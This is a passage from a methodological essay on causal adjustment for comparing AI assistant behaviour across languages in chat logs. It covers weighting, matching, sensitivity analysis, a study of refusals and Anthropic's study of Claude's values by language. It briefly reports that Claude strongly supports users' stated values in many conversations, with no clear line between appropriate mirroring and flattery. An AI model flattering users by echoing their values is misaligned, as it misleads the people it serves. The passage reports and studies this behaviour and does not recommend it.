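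In a comparison group of 20 international students in Curaçao, English also fell, from 99.0% of messages to 87.1% when they discussed culture, and the drop remained significant after correction. However, every student discussed culture second, and some may have felt freer to switch languages by then. The study is therefore modest evidence that topic affects language choice.

The donated histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan show the same pattern on a much larger scale. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared conversations where users mainly wanted a task done with those where they mainly expressed feelings or reflections. In India, 11.4% of the task conversations were in a language other than English, compared with 31.3% of the expressive ones. Most of the difference came from topic. Within the topics where expressive conversations were most common, the median gap was only 0.8 percentage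 points. A log of non-English conversations from India would therefore contain a larger share of personal conversations than a log of English ones, and an assistant that responds warmly to personal disclosures would look warmer in the non-English languages.

The size of this difference is uncertain. The language-detection software often mislabels Hindi and Urdu written in Latin letters, and a human agreed with only about a third of the grader's "expressive" labels. Portuguese is Brazil's main language, but it was less common there in expressive conversations (76.3%) than in task conversations (85.2%), which complicates the idea that people turn to their mother tongue for personal matters. Errors in detecting the language of short, chatty messages could explain part of the pattern in all four countries.

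Language choice can also have practical causes. *AI-Based Speaking Assistant* (2025) describes a tool that helps non-native speakers take part in English conversations. When users explained their reasons for a view, 23 of their 34 inputs mixed English with their native language, while all 16 keyword-only inputs were in English. One user said, "If the English words are too long, I will use Chinese input". In a pilot for *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of how bilingual people read charts, every Tamil and Arabic speaker wrote their free-text answers in English because they found typing in their own script slow and unfamiliar. Someone who writes to an assistant in English may therefore have preferred to use Arabic.

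### How the model shapes its own users

Two-thirds of the students in Curaçao and Aruba named English as the language they use most with AI, although Creole was the most common choice with family and friends and Dutch was the most common at university. Bush and colleagues suggest that the students may have expected the chatbot to work best in English. They cite Choi and colleagues, who found that multilingual people avoided languages they did not expect a conversational agent to handle, and changed how they spoke after failed attempts.

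When users avoid a language that an assistant handles badly, they can create a feedback loop. Suppose an assistant answers technical questions badly in Hindi. A bilingual programmer tries Hindi, gets a poor answer and switches to English, while people who know only Hindi must put up with poor answers or stop asking. Technical requests then become rarer in the Hindi log.

Suppose an assistant receives 100 requests in Hindi, half technical and half personal, and gives warm answers to 10% of the technical requests and 80% of the personal ones. Overall, 45% of its answers are warm. If users make 40 of the 50 technical requests in English instead, 68% of the answers to the remaining Hindi requests are warm, although the model has not changed.

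This rise is by definition a user-population effect, because only the request mix has changed. But the model's weakness in Hindi caused that change. Averaging the model effect over the remaining Hindi requests would also give little weight to the technical questions that the assistant handles badly. A developer who tested only what people now ask in Hindi could conclude that the assistant works well in Hindi. To find the weakness, the developer would also have to take the requests that Hindi speakers now make in English and test them in Hindi.

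The evidence for this loop is only suggestive. Bush and colleagues did not ask students why they chose English, and the chatbot's English greeting may have encouraged it. Students would also show the same pattern if their keyboards made other languages awkward to type. If avoidance is common, though, it could outlast the original problem, because Hicke and Tomlinson found that people rarely change how they use an assistant. Someone who gave up on Hindi years ago might still write in English after the model's Hindi has improved.

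### Who ends up in a public log

Each public log attracts its own kind of user, and the mix of languages varies greatly between logs. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) counts 22,877 Russian conversations in a WildChat sample of about 180,000, more than five times the 4,193 in Spanish. It lists more conversations in Latin (1,239) than in Arabic (863), probably because of errors in language detection. Hindi and Japanese are too rare to have their own entries. In the shared links that Yan and colleagues collected, by contrast, Japanese is second only to English, at 18.0%. In both logs, the shares of these languages are far from proportional to their numbers of speakers.

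The free chatbot behind WildChat ran on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and Tamkin and colleagues found many requests there to write prompts for image generators. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which came from a demonstration site and Chatbot Arena, had more conversations that tested the models' abilities and limits. Comparing Russian and Spanish conversations in either log therefore mostly compares AI enthusiasts who speak Russian with AI enthusiasts who speak Spanish.

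Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Bing Copilot and found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. They also found many prompts built from identical templates, for tasks such as translation, that looked more like automated requests than conversation. A single program could send thousands of requests in a less common language and dominate that language's average.

It is also hard to tell which conversations come from the same person. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that LMSYS-Chat-1M came from up to 210,000 network addresses, or about five conversations per address, but the dataset has no user identifiers. WildChat's scrambled addresses identify users only roughly, since several people can share an address and one person can use several. To remove shared networks, Hicke and Tomlinson excluded addresses with more than 161 conversations,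 or with more than three countries, states or languages. This filter makes sense for studying individual users, but in a comparison of languages it could also remove some of the most multilingual people.

Neither log records users' age, gender or education. An analyst can see that a conversation is in Hindi and came from India, but not whether people who write in Hindi are older or less educated than those who write in English, so no adjustment can correct directly for such differences.

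Some smaller collections do include personal details. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella asked participants for their age and gender. *WildSEEK* (2026) draws on a set of 6,482 prompts that Bassignana and colleagues gathered from about 1,000 people from different socioeconomic groups. But each person donated at most ten prompts and may have left out the private or emotional requests that matter most for a study of warmth.

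## Adjusting logs for differences between users

Adjustment uses the requests sent in language A to estimate M(P_B, A), the model's average if language B's requests had arrived in A. The methods differ mainly in how they make A's requests comparable to B's.

The earlier example shows how they work, with one change. Let the model be 10 percentage points warmer in B for feedback and equally warm in both languages for support, and let the log hold 1,000 conversations in each language:

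| | Warm answers to feedback requests | Warm answers to support requests | All warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 280 of 700 (40%) | 240 of 300 (80%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) |
| Language B | 150 of 300 (50%) | 560 of 700 (80%) | 710 of 1,000 (71%) |

The gap in the log is now 19 points.

### Standardization and weighting

*Standardization* recomputes A's average as if A's users had sent B's mix of requests. Let x stand for the recorded features of a request, which statisticians call *covariates*. Here x is just the kind of request. The analyst takes A's rate of warm answers for each value of x and averages those rates using B's shares:

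Estimate of M(P_B, A) = sum over x of (share of B's requests with x) × (A's warm rate for x)

This gives 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 80% = 68%. The model effect is then 71% − 68% = 3 points, and the user-population effect is 68% − 52% = 16 points.

*Inverse-propensity weighting* gives the same 68% by counting some conversations more than others. The *propensity score*, e(x), is the probability that a request with features x is in B. In this log it is 0.3 for feedback and 0.7 for support. Each conversation in A gets the weight e(x) / (1 − e(x)), which is 3/7 for feedback and 7/3 for support. The 280 warm answers to feedback then count as 120 and the 240 warm answers to support count as 560, for a total of 680 out of a weighted 1,000.

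With one covariate, the two methods are the same arithmetic in a different order. With dozens of covariates, most combinations occur too rarely to give a reliable rate. Standardization then needs a model that predicts warmth from x, while weighting needs a model that predicts the language from x. Weighting also becomes unstable when a kind of request is rare in A. If 98% of the requests of one kind are in B, each such request in A counts as 49 conversations, and a single unusual answer can change the result.

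Whichever method the analyst uses, x should describe only the request as the user sent it. It should exclude post-treatment variables such as the number of turns, which the model's first answer may have affected.

### The choice of reference mix

The analyst could equally well reweight B's conversations to match A's mix. The warm rate in B would then be 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 80% = 59%, and the split would change:

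| Reference mix | Model effect | User-population effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's requests | 71 − 68 = 3 points | 68 − 52 = 16 points | 19 points |
| A's requests | 59 − 52 = 7 points | 71 − 59 = 12 points | 19 points |

The model effect more than doubles because A's users ask for feedback more often, and feedback requests are where the model's behavior differs. Social scientists call this split the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, after researchers who developed it between 1955 and 1973, and have used it to study, for example, the pay gap between men and women. They call the part due to covariates "explained" and the rest "unexplained". If B's users also write more warmly and x does not record it, the resulting difference is counted in the unexplained part, where an analyst could mistake it for a model effect.

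The choice of reference group can change the direction of a result as well as its size. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) compared deaths among men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of one hospital dataset. With linear regression, changing the reference group reversed the sign of at least one of the two parts in 27 subsets, though the reversal was statistically significant at the 5% level in only two of them. Using TabPFN, a more flexible machine-learning model, did not solve the problem, as it produced 76 reversals, 19 of them significant.

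In one subset, men's mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. With women as the reference, differences in the patients' condition at admission added 2.1 points to men's mortality. With men as the reference, the same differences lowered it by 0.7 points, although that figure was not distinguishable from zero. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both results and warn against averaging them, because an average can hide a difference in sign.

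The model effect cannot change sign in this example, because the model is at least as warm in B for both kinds of request. The sign can change only if the model is warmer in B for some requests and less warm for others, as in the earlier example. The two versions are useful for different practical questions when comparing languages, as explained earlier, although Quintero and colleagues doubt that this is true in their hospital example.

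Dividing the model effect among individual features of the requests can also mislead analysts. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, proved that two popular tools for this can report differences in how outcomes depend on features when there are none. Suppose each emotional word in a request adds one point to the warmth score in both languages, and B's users write five more such words on average. Functional ANOVA, one of the two tools, would report a difference of −5 points in how the model responds to emotional words in B, and an offsetting +5 points in the baseline. The total is correctly zero, but an analyst who looked only at the emotional words would wrongly conclude that the model responds to them differently in B.

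### What a regression coefficient averages

Many analysts would regress warmth on language and kind of request, and report the coefficient on language as the adjusted difference. That coefficient depends on how many conversations were collected in each language, even when the model and the users stay the same. In the example, it is 5 points, which matches the difference under neither reference mix. It would be 3.4 points if the log held ten times as many conversations in A, with the same mix of requests, and 6.6 points if it held ten times as many in B.

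This happens because the regression assumes that language has the same effect on every request. When the effect varies, the weight each kind of request gets in the coefficient depends on how evenly it is split between the two languages. *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous* (Słoczyński, 2018) shows that the coefficient is a weighted average of the effects for the two groups, with more weight on the smaller group. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) gives an example from LinkedIn job postings, 13% of which were for remote work. Remote jobs paid about 15% more than comparable on-site jobs when averaged over the kinds of work that remote jobs involve, and about 24% more when averaged over the kinds that on-site jobs involve. The regression put 81% of its weight on the remote group and gave an estimate of about 16%.

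A regression that compares a large English log with a small Hindi one will mostly estimate the difference between languages on the kinds of requests Hindi users make, even if the analyst never chose that mix. To control the mix, the analyst can fit a separate model of warmth for each language, predict how warm the reply to every request would be in both languages, and average the differences over a stated mix of requests.

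### Combining an outcome model with weights

An outcome model can be wrong, and so can a propensity model. The *doubly robust* estimator uses both, and needs only one of them to be right. Let m(x) be the outcome model's prediction of the warm rate in A for requests with features x, and let Y be 1 if an answer was warm and 0 if it was not. Then:

Estimate of M(P_B, A) = average of m(x) over B's requests + weighted average of [Y − m(x)] over A's requests

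The weights are e(x) / (1 − e(x)), as before. The first term is the standardization estimate, and the second corrects it using the outcome model's errors on A's actual conversations.

Suppose the outcome model ignores the kind of request and predicts 52% for everything, so the first term is 52%, which is 16 points too low. In A, the predictions are 12 points too high for feedback and 28 points too low for support. After weighting, feedback makes up 30% of A's conversations and support 70%, so the correction is 0.3 × (−12) + 0.7 × 28 = 16 points, which brings the estimate to the correct 68%. If instead the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average zero for each kind of request, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

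Flexible machine-learning models can fit chance patterns in their training data, which biases the estimate. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual safeguard, *cross-fitting*, in which the analyst fits the models on one part of the data, applies them to another part, and then swaps the two. Neither cross-fitting nor double robustness helps if x leaves out something important, because it is then missing from both models.

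### Assumptions when the treatment is language

Bach and colleagues explain the assumptions behind adjustment with a case from the travel site Booking.com. The company wanted to know whether customers who add a product such as a taxi to a hotel booking later book more often. Loyal customers may do both, so an analyst who cannot measure loyalty would overestimate the effect of the taxi. *No unmeasured confounding* is the condition that no such factor is missing from the adjustment. For language, it means that if all requests arrived in A, those from B's users would get answers as warm, on average, as those from A's users with the same x.

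A model responds only to its input (including anything the assistant remembers), so a user's age or loyalty can affect the first answer only by changing that input. When comparing languages, an analyst with the complete input therefore has every confounder, an unusual advantage that analysts of Booking.com's customers never have.

The complete input also reveals the language, which is a problem because adjustment requires *overlap*. Requests with the same x must occur in both languages, so that e(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1. If x is the full text, every Hindi request has a score of 1 and every English request has a score of 0, so there are no comparable requests. If x is limited to "feedback or support", overlap is excellent, but x omits most of what the model responds to. An analyst has to find features between these extremes.

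*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) studies this problem for treatments that are part of a text, such as whether a product review is positive, and proves a limit on overlap. If the best possible classifier misidentifies the treatment in a share R of texts, then at most R/α of the texts can have a propensity score between α and 1 − α. If software can tell two languages apart with 99.9% accuracy, R is at most 0.001, so at most 1% of messages can have a score between 0.1 and 0.9.

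They also ran simulations in which the true effect was 0.5. With no adjustment, the estimate was off by 0.110 on average. Weighting on features learned from the full text only reduced the error to 0.090, because almost every document had a score below 0.1 or above 0.9. Removing the words that defined the treatment before learning the features cut the error to 0.009. Erasing everything that predicted the treatment (in a linear model) brought the error back to 0.110, because confounders also predict the treatment and so were erased too. For example, if B's users ask for emotional support more often, then a request for support helps predict that the language is B. Erasing everything that predicts the language would also erase this feature, which is the one that most needs adjustment.

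Removing the telltale words works for positive reviews but not for languages, since nearly every word in a Hindi message shows that it is Hindi. The analyst needs features that describe a message's content without revealing its language, such as labels for topic and tone, or a translation of every request into one language. Translations may still reveal the original language through details such as place names and unusual phrasing.

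*Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) distinguishes a real lack of overlap from an apparent one, in which irrelevant words make two groups look separate although their confounding features overlap. For example, users can ask for feedback on a cover letter in Hindi or English, even though the wording differs. The lack of overlap is real for requests such as checking Hindi spelling, so a study has to exclude them.

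### Matching on text

Matching is a more direct way to find comparable requests. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The analyst computes an embedding for each opening message, pairs each request in B with the most similar one in A, discards pairs that are not similar enough, and averages the difference in warmth over the rest. This average estimates the model effect for the requests in B that have a match.

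How well this adjustment works depends on what information the embedding preserves. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) studies embeddings that average over a text's words, under a simplified model in which each document is a mixture of topics. Under that model, controlling for such an embedding is equivalent to controlling for the topic mixture, so it removes only the confounding that the topics capture. For example, if B's users apologize more often and the assistant answers apologies more warmly, matching on topic won't remove the resulting difference in warmth.

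Embeddings from multilingual models also encode the language of the text. In *LANGSAE EDITING*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) searched a collection of parallel passages in ten languages. Among the top 20 results for each Chinese query, excluding correct answers, an average of 17.0 passages were in Chinese and 0.4 were in other languages. They then removed the parts of the embeddings that were active in nearly all texts of a language, which reduced the Chinese passages to 5.3 and raised the others to 7.9. This approach should preserve most information about topics, since no topic occurs in nearly every text, but they tested it on search, not on causal adjustment. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) found a strong bias toward the query's language in some widely used models and a much weaker one in a model called Nomic.

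An analyst can avoid part of the problem by searching only A's requests for matches. But a similarity cutoff that works within one language may then reject good matches across two. Matching can also be fragile. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) added a measure of censorship-related words to several methods of adjusting for text, and matching was the least robust to the change.

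### Errors in the labels

Adjustment also assumes that x is correct. Suppose the grader mislabels a random 10% of requests in each language, marking feedback requests as support and support requests as feedback. The "feedback" group in A now contains some support requests and the "support" group some feedback requests, so their warm rates move closer together, to 41.8% and 71.8%. B's mix also appears to be 34% feedback instead of 30%. Standardization then gives 61.6% instead of 68%, and the estimated model effect rises from 3 points to 9.4 because the adjustment removes only part of the difference between the mixes.

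Errors in the language tag matter too, particularly if they are related to the outcome. Farahat used a language model to label job postings as remote or on-site. The model mislabeled fewer than 1% of the on-site jobs in most groups of postings, but it missed 55% of the remote ones. The missed jobs paid about 8% more than similar remote jobs that it caught, because they tended to have long descriptions that mentioned remote work only once. As a result, the regression understated the pay gap by nearly 40%. In 200 samples as large as the original, the 95% confidence interval never contained the correct value, and collecting more postings would not have helped.

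A log could have the same fault. People who write Hindi in Latin letters may be more casual than those who use Devanagari. If language-detection software files their messages under another language, the remaining Hindi log will make Hindi users look more formal than they are. Checking a sample of conversations tagged as Hindi would not reveal this, since those tags may all be correct. Farahat recommends having people read samples from both groups without seeing the outcome, so a researcher should also look for Hindi among the conversations tagged as something else.

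### A worked case: what refusals do to users

Kireyev's study of refusals applies most of these methods to WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M to estimate how refusing a user's first request affects whether they send another message. A simple comparison is misleading because refusals mostly follow risky prompts, and people who send those are less likely to continue even without a refusal. For Koala-13B, an early open model, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. After adjustment, the difference was about 3 points and no longer statistically significant.

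The study's main advantage is that a model may randomly refuse a prompt on one occasion and answer it on another. One request, for an episode of a children's series in which a character hypnotizes her cousin, appears word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The model refused nine times and complied once, and the prompt's wording can't explain which of the ten users got the answer.

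Few prompts repeat exactly, so Kireyev describes each one by an embedding of 1,024 numbers and a score for how risky it is. The study then compares four estimates of the effect on users whose requests the model refused:

- matching prompts on the risk score alone;
- matching on both the embedding and the risk score;
- the doubly robust estimator with cross-fitting;
- the doubly robust estimator without prompts whose propensity score is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

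In the doubly robust version, the outcome model predicted that one of the nine refused users had a 29% chance of continuing if the model had complied. The user left, which counts as evidence that refusals drive people away. The user who got an answer also left, despite a predicted 37% chance of continuing. This second result corrects the outcome model in the other direction. Averaging over all 36,410 conversations with that model gives an effect of −13.4 points.

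The table shows some of the results, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the main estimate:

| Model and log | Risk score only | Embedding and score | Doubly robust | Doubly robust, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala-13B, LMSYS | −16.0 | −10.6 | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) | −3.5 |
| Vicuna-33B, LMSYS | −32.8 | −12.8 | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | −10.4 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023), WildChat risky prompts | −14.7 | −30.6 | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | −14.8 |
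| GPT-4o, WildChat general sample | −7.6 | −8.0 | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | −7.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, WildChat risky prompts | +6.1 | +7.0 | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) | +9.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat, LMSYS | −22.4 | −14.5 | −24.5 (−36.1 to −12.9) | −18.0 |

Matching on the risk score alone often gives the most extreme figures because it can pair requests that have little in common. For example, it matched a request for "python code to destroy world" with a multiple-choice question about a facial nerve because the two had similar scores. An analyst who compared languages after matching only on broad topic could get pairs almost as poor.

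Overlap was weak for Llama-2-13B-chat, which refused 68% of risky prompts. Nearly half of its prompts had a propensity score above 0.9, and few answered prompts were comparable, so the estimate depended heavily on extrapolation. Kireyev left it out of the main results. Thirteen of the 19 combinations of model and log passed the checks. Refusals significantly reduced continuation in seven of them, by 2.9 to 17.4 points, and had no clear effect in the other six.

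GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model whose refusals seemed to make people continue. Treating every conversation as independent gives an interval of +6.0 to +10.3 points, which makes the result look certain. But many of the conversations came from the same users, who kept resubmitting prompts that the model had refused. Accounting for this widens the interval to between −5.9 and +22.2 points, which includes zero. The same correction matters when comparing languages, especially when a few people wrote much of the log in one language.

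The four estimates all assume that the embedding and risk score capture everything relevant, so agreement between them can't confirm that assumption. Kireyev tests it with *Rosenbaum bounds*. With no hidden confounder, two matched prompts have the same odds of refusal. Kireyev supposes that a hidden factor multiplies those odds by a number, Γ, and finds the Γ at which the result stops being statistically significant. In six of the 13 main cases, this Γ was above 3 for at least one way of matching, a level researchers usually consider strong.

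The content of prompts can evidently be a strong enough confounder to undo a result that passes this test. One of the six was GPT-4o mini on general WildChat traffic, which had a Γ of 4.94 when Kireyev matched on the risk score alone. Koala-13B passed on the same kind of matching. For GPT-4o mini, that method put the effect at −13.1 points, but the doubly robust estimate, which also used the text, was −1.0 and not significant.

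### Why language has no such lottery

This randomness doesn't affect the language of a request, which the user chooses before the model runs. Sampling happens after the prompt arrives, so running the model again on a Hindi request may turn a refusal into an answer but can't change the request's language.

Comparing near-identical requests in two languages still leaves differences between users. When the same prompt gets both a refusal and an answer, random sampling is a known reason for the difference. But when the same question appears in Hindi and English, either two people wrote it, or one person switched languages for some reason and may have written differently as a result. Kireyev studied only English prompts and suggests that the design could extend to other languages. It could measure how a refusal affects Hindi speakers, for instance, but not how writing in Hindi affects the model.

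Adjusted comparisons of languages therefore depend on how well x describes the requests and on the mix of requests. In Kireyev's study, a refusal by the same version of GPT-4o reduced continuation by 7.6 points in WildChat's general sample and by 2.9 points in the sample of risky prompts.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a missing confounder would need to be to change a conclusion. Hait (2026), in *confoundvis*, presents software for this that includes a simple formula for differences in percentage points:

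Corrected difference = adjusted difference − δ × (p_B − p_A)

δ is how much the hidden feature raises the chance of a warm answer, and p_B and p_A are the shares of B's and A's requests that have the feature, among requests with the same x. In the example, the adjusted difference on B's mix is 3 points. Suppose that 40% of B's requests and 20% of A's open with a friendly greeting, and that x does not record it. If a greeting makes a warm answer 15 points more likely, greetings account for 15 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 3 points, which leaves no model effect. If greetings were more common in A instead, the true model effect would be larger than 3 points.

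Whether 15 points is plausible depends on what else affects warmth. Researchers often compare the hidden confounder with the strongest one they measured, as *Real Effect or Bias?* (2023) recommends. In the example, asking for support rather than feedback makes a warm answer in A 40 points more likely, and support is 40 points more common in B, so the kind of request accounts for 16 points of the gap. A hidden confounder with less than a fifth of that influence would remove the model effect. The result is fragile because tone alone could plausibly matter that much.

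The threshold can be a difference too small to matter instead of zero. Hait reanalyzed data on 5,735 critically ill patients, in which inserting a catheter into the heart was associated with 6.3 more deaths per 100 patients. A hidden condition present in 40% of patients with a catheter and 20% of the others would have to multiply the odds of death by 6.37 to explain the whole difference, but only by 3.39 to reduce it to two deaths per 100, Hait's example of a difference too small to change practice. The measured conditions changed the odds of death by a factor of at most about 1.4, so this result is harder to explain away than the one for warmth. A developer could set a similar threshold, such as the smallest difference in warmth that users would notice.

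Other measures summarize in one number how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a difference. One is the *E-value*, which equals R + √(R × (R − 1)), where R is the ratio of the two rates. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives the example of a ratio of 1.3, which has an E-value of 1.92. A confounder could explain that ratio only if it were associated with both the treatment and the outcome by a factor of at least 1.92, or more strongly with one and less with the other. In the warmth example, R is 71/68, or 1.04, and the E-value is only 1.26, so a weaker confounder could explain the difference.

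Bach and colleagues use a more general formula that works with machine-learning estimates:

Bias² = ρ² × C_Y² × C_D² × S²

C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the hidden confounder explains, and C_D² measures how much the confounder improves predictions of which group a case belongs to. ρ² measures how strongly these two influences are correlated, and S² is a scale that the analyst can estimate from the data. When the groups are languages, the hidden confounder has to be a feature that can occur in either language, such as friendliness. The exact wording would predict the language almost perfectly, so C_D² would become enormous and the formula would allow a bias of almost any size.

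## Anthropic's adjusted comparison of twenty languages

In a July 2026 study, Anthropic adjusted data from real conversations on Claude.ai, its assistant's public website, and concluded that the values Claude expresses vary with the language of the conversation. How much this finding reflects the model rather than its users depends on what the adjustment removed.

### How the study measured values

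The study builds on *Values in the Wild*, in which Huang and colleagues sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and had Claude name the values its own answers expressed. They defined a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence an answer, such as "clarity" or "harm prevention". They found 3,307 values, three-quarters of which each occurred less than 0.04% of the time.

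For the 2026 study, Anthropic merged these values by hand into 339 broader ones. The researchers then sampled 309,815 conversations in which the user had given Claude a subjective task. They drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on the site, with about 5,000 conversations for each model in each language. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026, and Sonnet 4.6 did the labeling. It marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in Claude's side of the conversation. The researchers used the same process to label the user's values, the task and the topic.

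Anthropic then used dimensionality reduction, which finds labels that tend to occur together, to place every conversation on four axes. For example, answers labeled "warm" were often also labeled "encouraging" and less often "rigorous", so "warm" and "encouraging" move a conversation toward one end of an axis and "rigorous" moves it toward the other.

| Axis | Typical values at each end | Languages furthest toward each end |
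|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | accommodation / harm reduction | Arabic / English |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | encouragement / accuracy | Hindi and Arabic / English and Russian |
| Depth vs. Brevity | nuance / compliance | English / Arabic |
| Candor vs. Execution | honesty / results orientation | Dutch / Indonesian |

The assistant's responses differed most across languages on Warmth vs. Rigor and Candor vs. Execution. In Hindi and Arabic, warmth consisted of polite language, humor and praise for the user's ideas. In English and Russian, rigor meant challenging assumptions, correcting details and asking for evidence.

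The four axes capture 15% of the variation in the labels. If the 339 labels were unrelated and varied equally, any four of them would capture about 1%, so the axes reflect a real pattern. But between 250 and 280 values contribute less than average to any given axis, so two languages could differ considerably on one of those values and still have similar profiles. The ends of an axis also aren't always opposites. The Decoder notes that candor and execution could appear in the same conversation, so Claude's lean toward candor in Dutch doesn't mean it gets less done.

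### How large the differences are

Anthropic measures positions in standard deviations (σ), a unit based on how much individual conversations vary. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.17σ toward warmth and 0.14σ toward deference, while Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24σ toward caution. Anthropic describes the differences between models as small relative to the variation across conversations. The 0.38σ gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on deference versus caution is one of the largest. If positions follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical.

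All positions are relative to the sample average, in which every language counts equally. "Claude leans toward rigor in English" therefore means that it leans toward rigor more in English than it does on average across these 20 languages. With a different set of languages, the same English conversations could fall nearer the middle.

Each language has about 15,500 conversations, so the margin of error for its average position is about 0.016σ, or somewhat more if a few people contributed many of the conversations. A difference of 0.2σ between two languages is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but a modest difference between their users could produce it.

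### The argument from controls to the model

Anthropic controlled for task, topic and user-expressed values to exclude differences in "what users were asking about or how they asked", and then describes how Claude behaves "given the same kind of request". In *One Model, Many Personalities*, a product manager writing as hilaryan (2026) went further and concluded that the differences "cannot be explained away by people in different languages simply asking different things".

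That conclusion follows only if several other things are true:

- The three controls capture every feature of the requests that differs between languages and affects Claude's answers.
- Comparable requests occur in all the languages.
- Claude's answers did not influence the controls or the choice of conversations.
- The labels mean the same thing in every language.

The Decoder reports that the 15% is a share of the variation left over after the controls, which suggests that the researchers removed the effects of the controls before building the axes. Doing this without taking language into account can shrink real differences between languages. In the previous section's example, a regression on language and kind of request gave a difference of 5 points. If the analyst instead subtracts the average for each kind of request across both languages and compares what remains, the difference falls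 to 4.2 points. The average for feedback includes some of B's extra warmth, so subtracting it removes part of the effect. Estimating the effects of language and the controls together avoids this.

### What the controls leave out

Controlling for task is worthwhile because Huang and colleagues found that Claude's values depend heavily on it. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, as was "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

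But one task label can cover requests that call for different answers. "Feedback on writing" could apply to a beginner's first poem or a consultant's sales pitch. Suppose Claude gives a warm answer to 70% of beginners and 30% of professionals in every language. If beginners send 30% of the feedback requests in language A and 60% in language B, the warm rates for feedback are 42% and 54%. Controlling for the task doesn't remove this 12-point gap, and the analyst would attribute it to the model.

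Finer labels would help, because broad ones can hide local uses, as in the donated ChatGPT histories. But it is hard to know when labels are fine enough, and some conversations don't fit a single label, such as one that starts with a cover letter and ends with the user's fear of unemployment. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude will give an answer about every conversation if the question requires one, even when there is little evidence. For example, Claude might infer that a user dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. Letting Claude mark a value as absent guards against this, but a question about the main task needs an explicit "none of these" option.

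The control for user values was meant to capture how people ask, but it probably captures only part of that. In the 2025 study, Huang and colleagues labeled only the values that users stated outright, partly to protect their privacy. If someone planning a family reunion wrote that they wanted it to strengthen family bonds, the label would be "family bonds". If they also mentioned the cost of a resort, the labeler was not supposed to infer that they cared about including poorer relatives. Under this rule, 54.9% of conversations received no user-value label. If the 2026 study followed a similar rule, its control would not capture how people asked in a large share of conversations.

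Tone, expertise and length are all missing from the controls that Anthropic lists. Each could plausibly affect its axes:

- An apologetic or affectionate opening may get a warmer answer, even if the user states no values.
- An expert who uses technical terms may get corrections where a beginner would get encouragement.
- A long, detailed prompt may call for a different amount of explanation than a one-line question.

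Anthropic suggests that Claude's values may respond to subtle differences in "topic, tone, and style" related to who is asking, and leaves this for future research. If they do, controlling for task, topic and stated values can't fully account for differences in how people ask.

A missing feature would not need a very large effect to matter. Suppose a friendly opening moves Claude's answer 0.5σ toward warmth and is 40 percentage points more common in one language than in another. The previous section's formula for a hidden confounder then gives a gap of 0.2σ between the two languages, which is larger than any model's position on the Warmth vs. Rigor axis. These numbers are invented but not extreme. Some missing features would be easy to add. Anthropic's analysis tool can already count a user's messages, so it could presumably also record the length of the first one. Adding tone would require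 another label from Claude.

### Whether comparable requests exist

Broad tasks such as feedback or advice surely occur in all 20 languages, so overlap is probably good when task is the only control. It gets much worse when the controls are combined. In the 2025 study, the most common user value, "authenticity", appeared in 3.8% of subjective conversations, and the fifth most common appeared in only 1.5%. At the 1.5% rate, a value would occur in about 230 of the 15,500 conversations in one language. Spread evenly over 50 tasks, that is fewer than five per task, before any division by topic.

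A regression can handle such small groups by assuming that effects add together, so that mentioning efficiency shifts Claude's answer by the same amount whether the user wants a wedding speech or a business plan. The 2025 results give some reason to doubt this assumption, because Huang and colleagues found that Claude's response to users' values varied with the task. Claude typically reframed those values when people asked about relationships or personal wellbeing, and strongly supported them more often in creative work. If users of two languages bring different combinations of tasks and values, an additive model can count some of the resulting difference in Claude's answers as an effect of language.

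### Controlling for what users say in reply

Controlling for users' values makes sense because Claude tends to mirror them. In the 2025 results, Anthropic counted "strong support" for users' values in 28.2% of conversations and could not tell when mirroring was appropriate and when it was flattery. But Claude's answers can also influence the values users express, so it matters whether a user expressed a value before or after Claude answered. For example, a user who gets a kind answer may then say how much they value kindness.

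The study labeled values once per conversation, so a user's value counts the same whether it appears in the first message or the tenth. User values that appear after Claude's first answer are post-treatment variables, and controlling for them can hide a real model effect.

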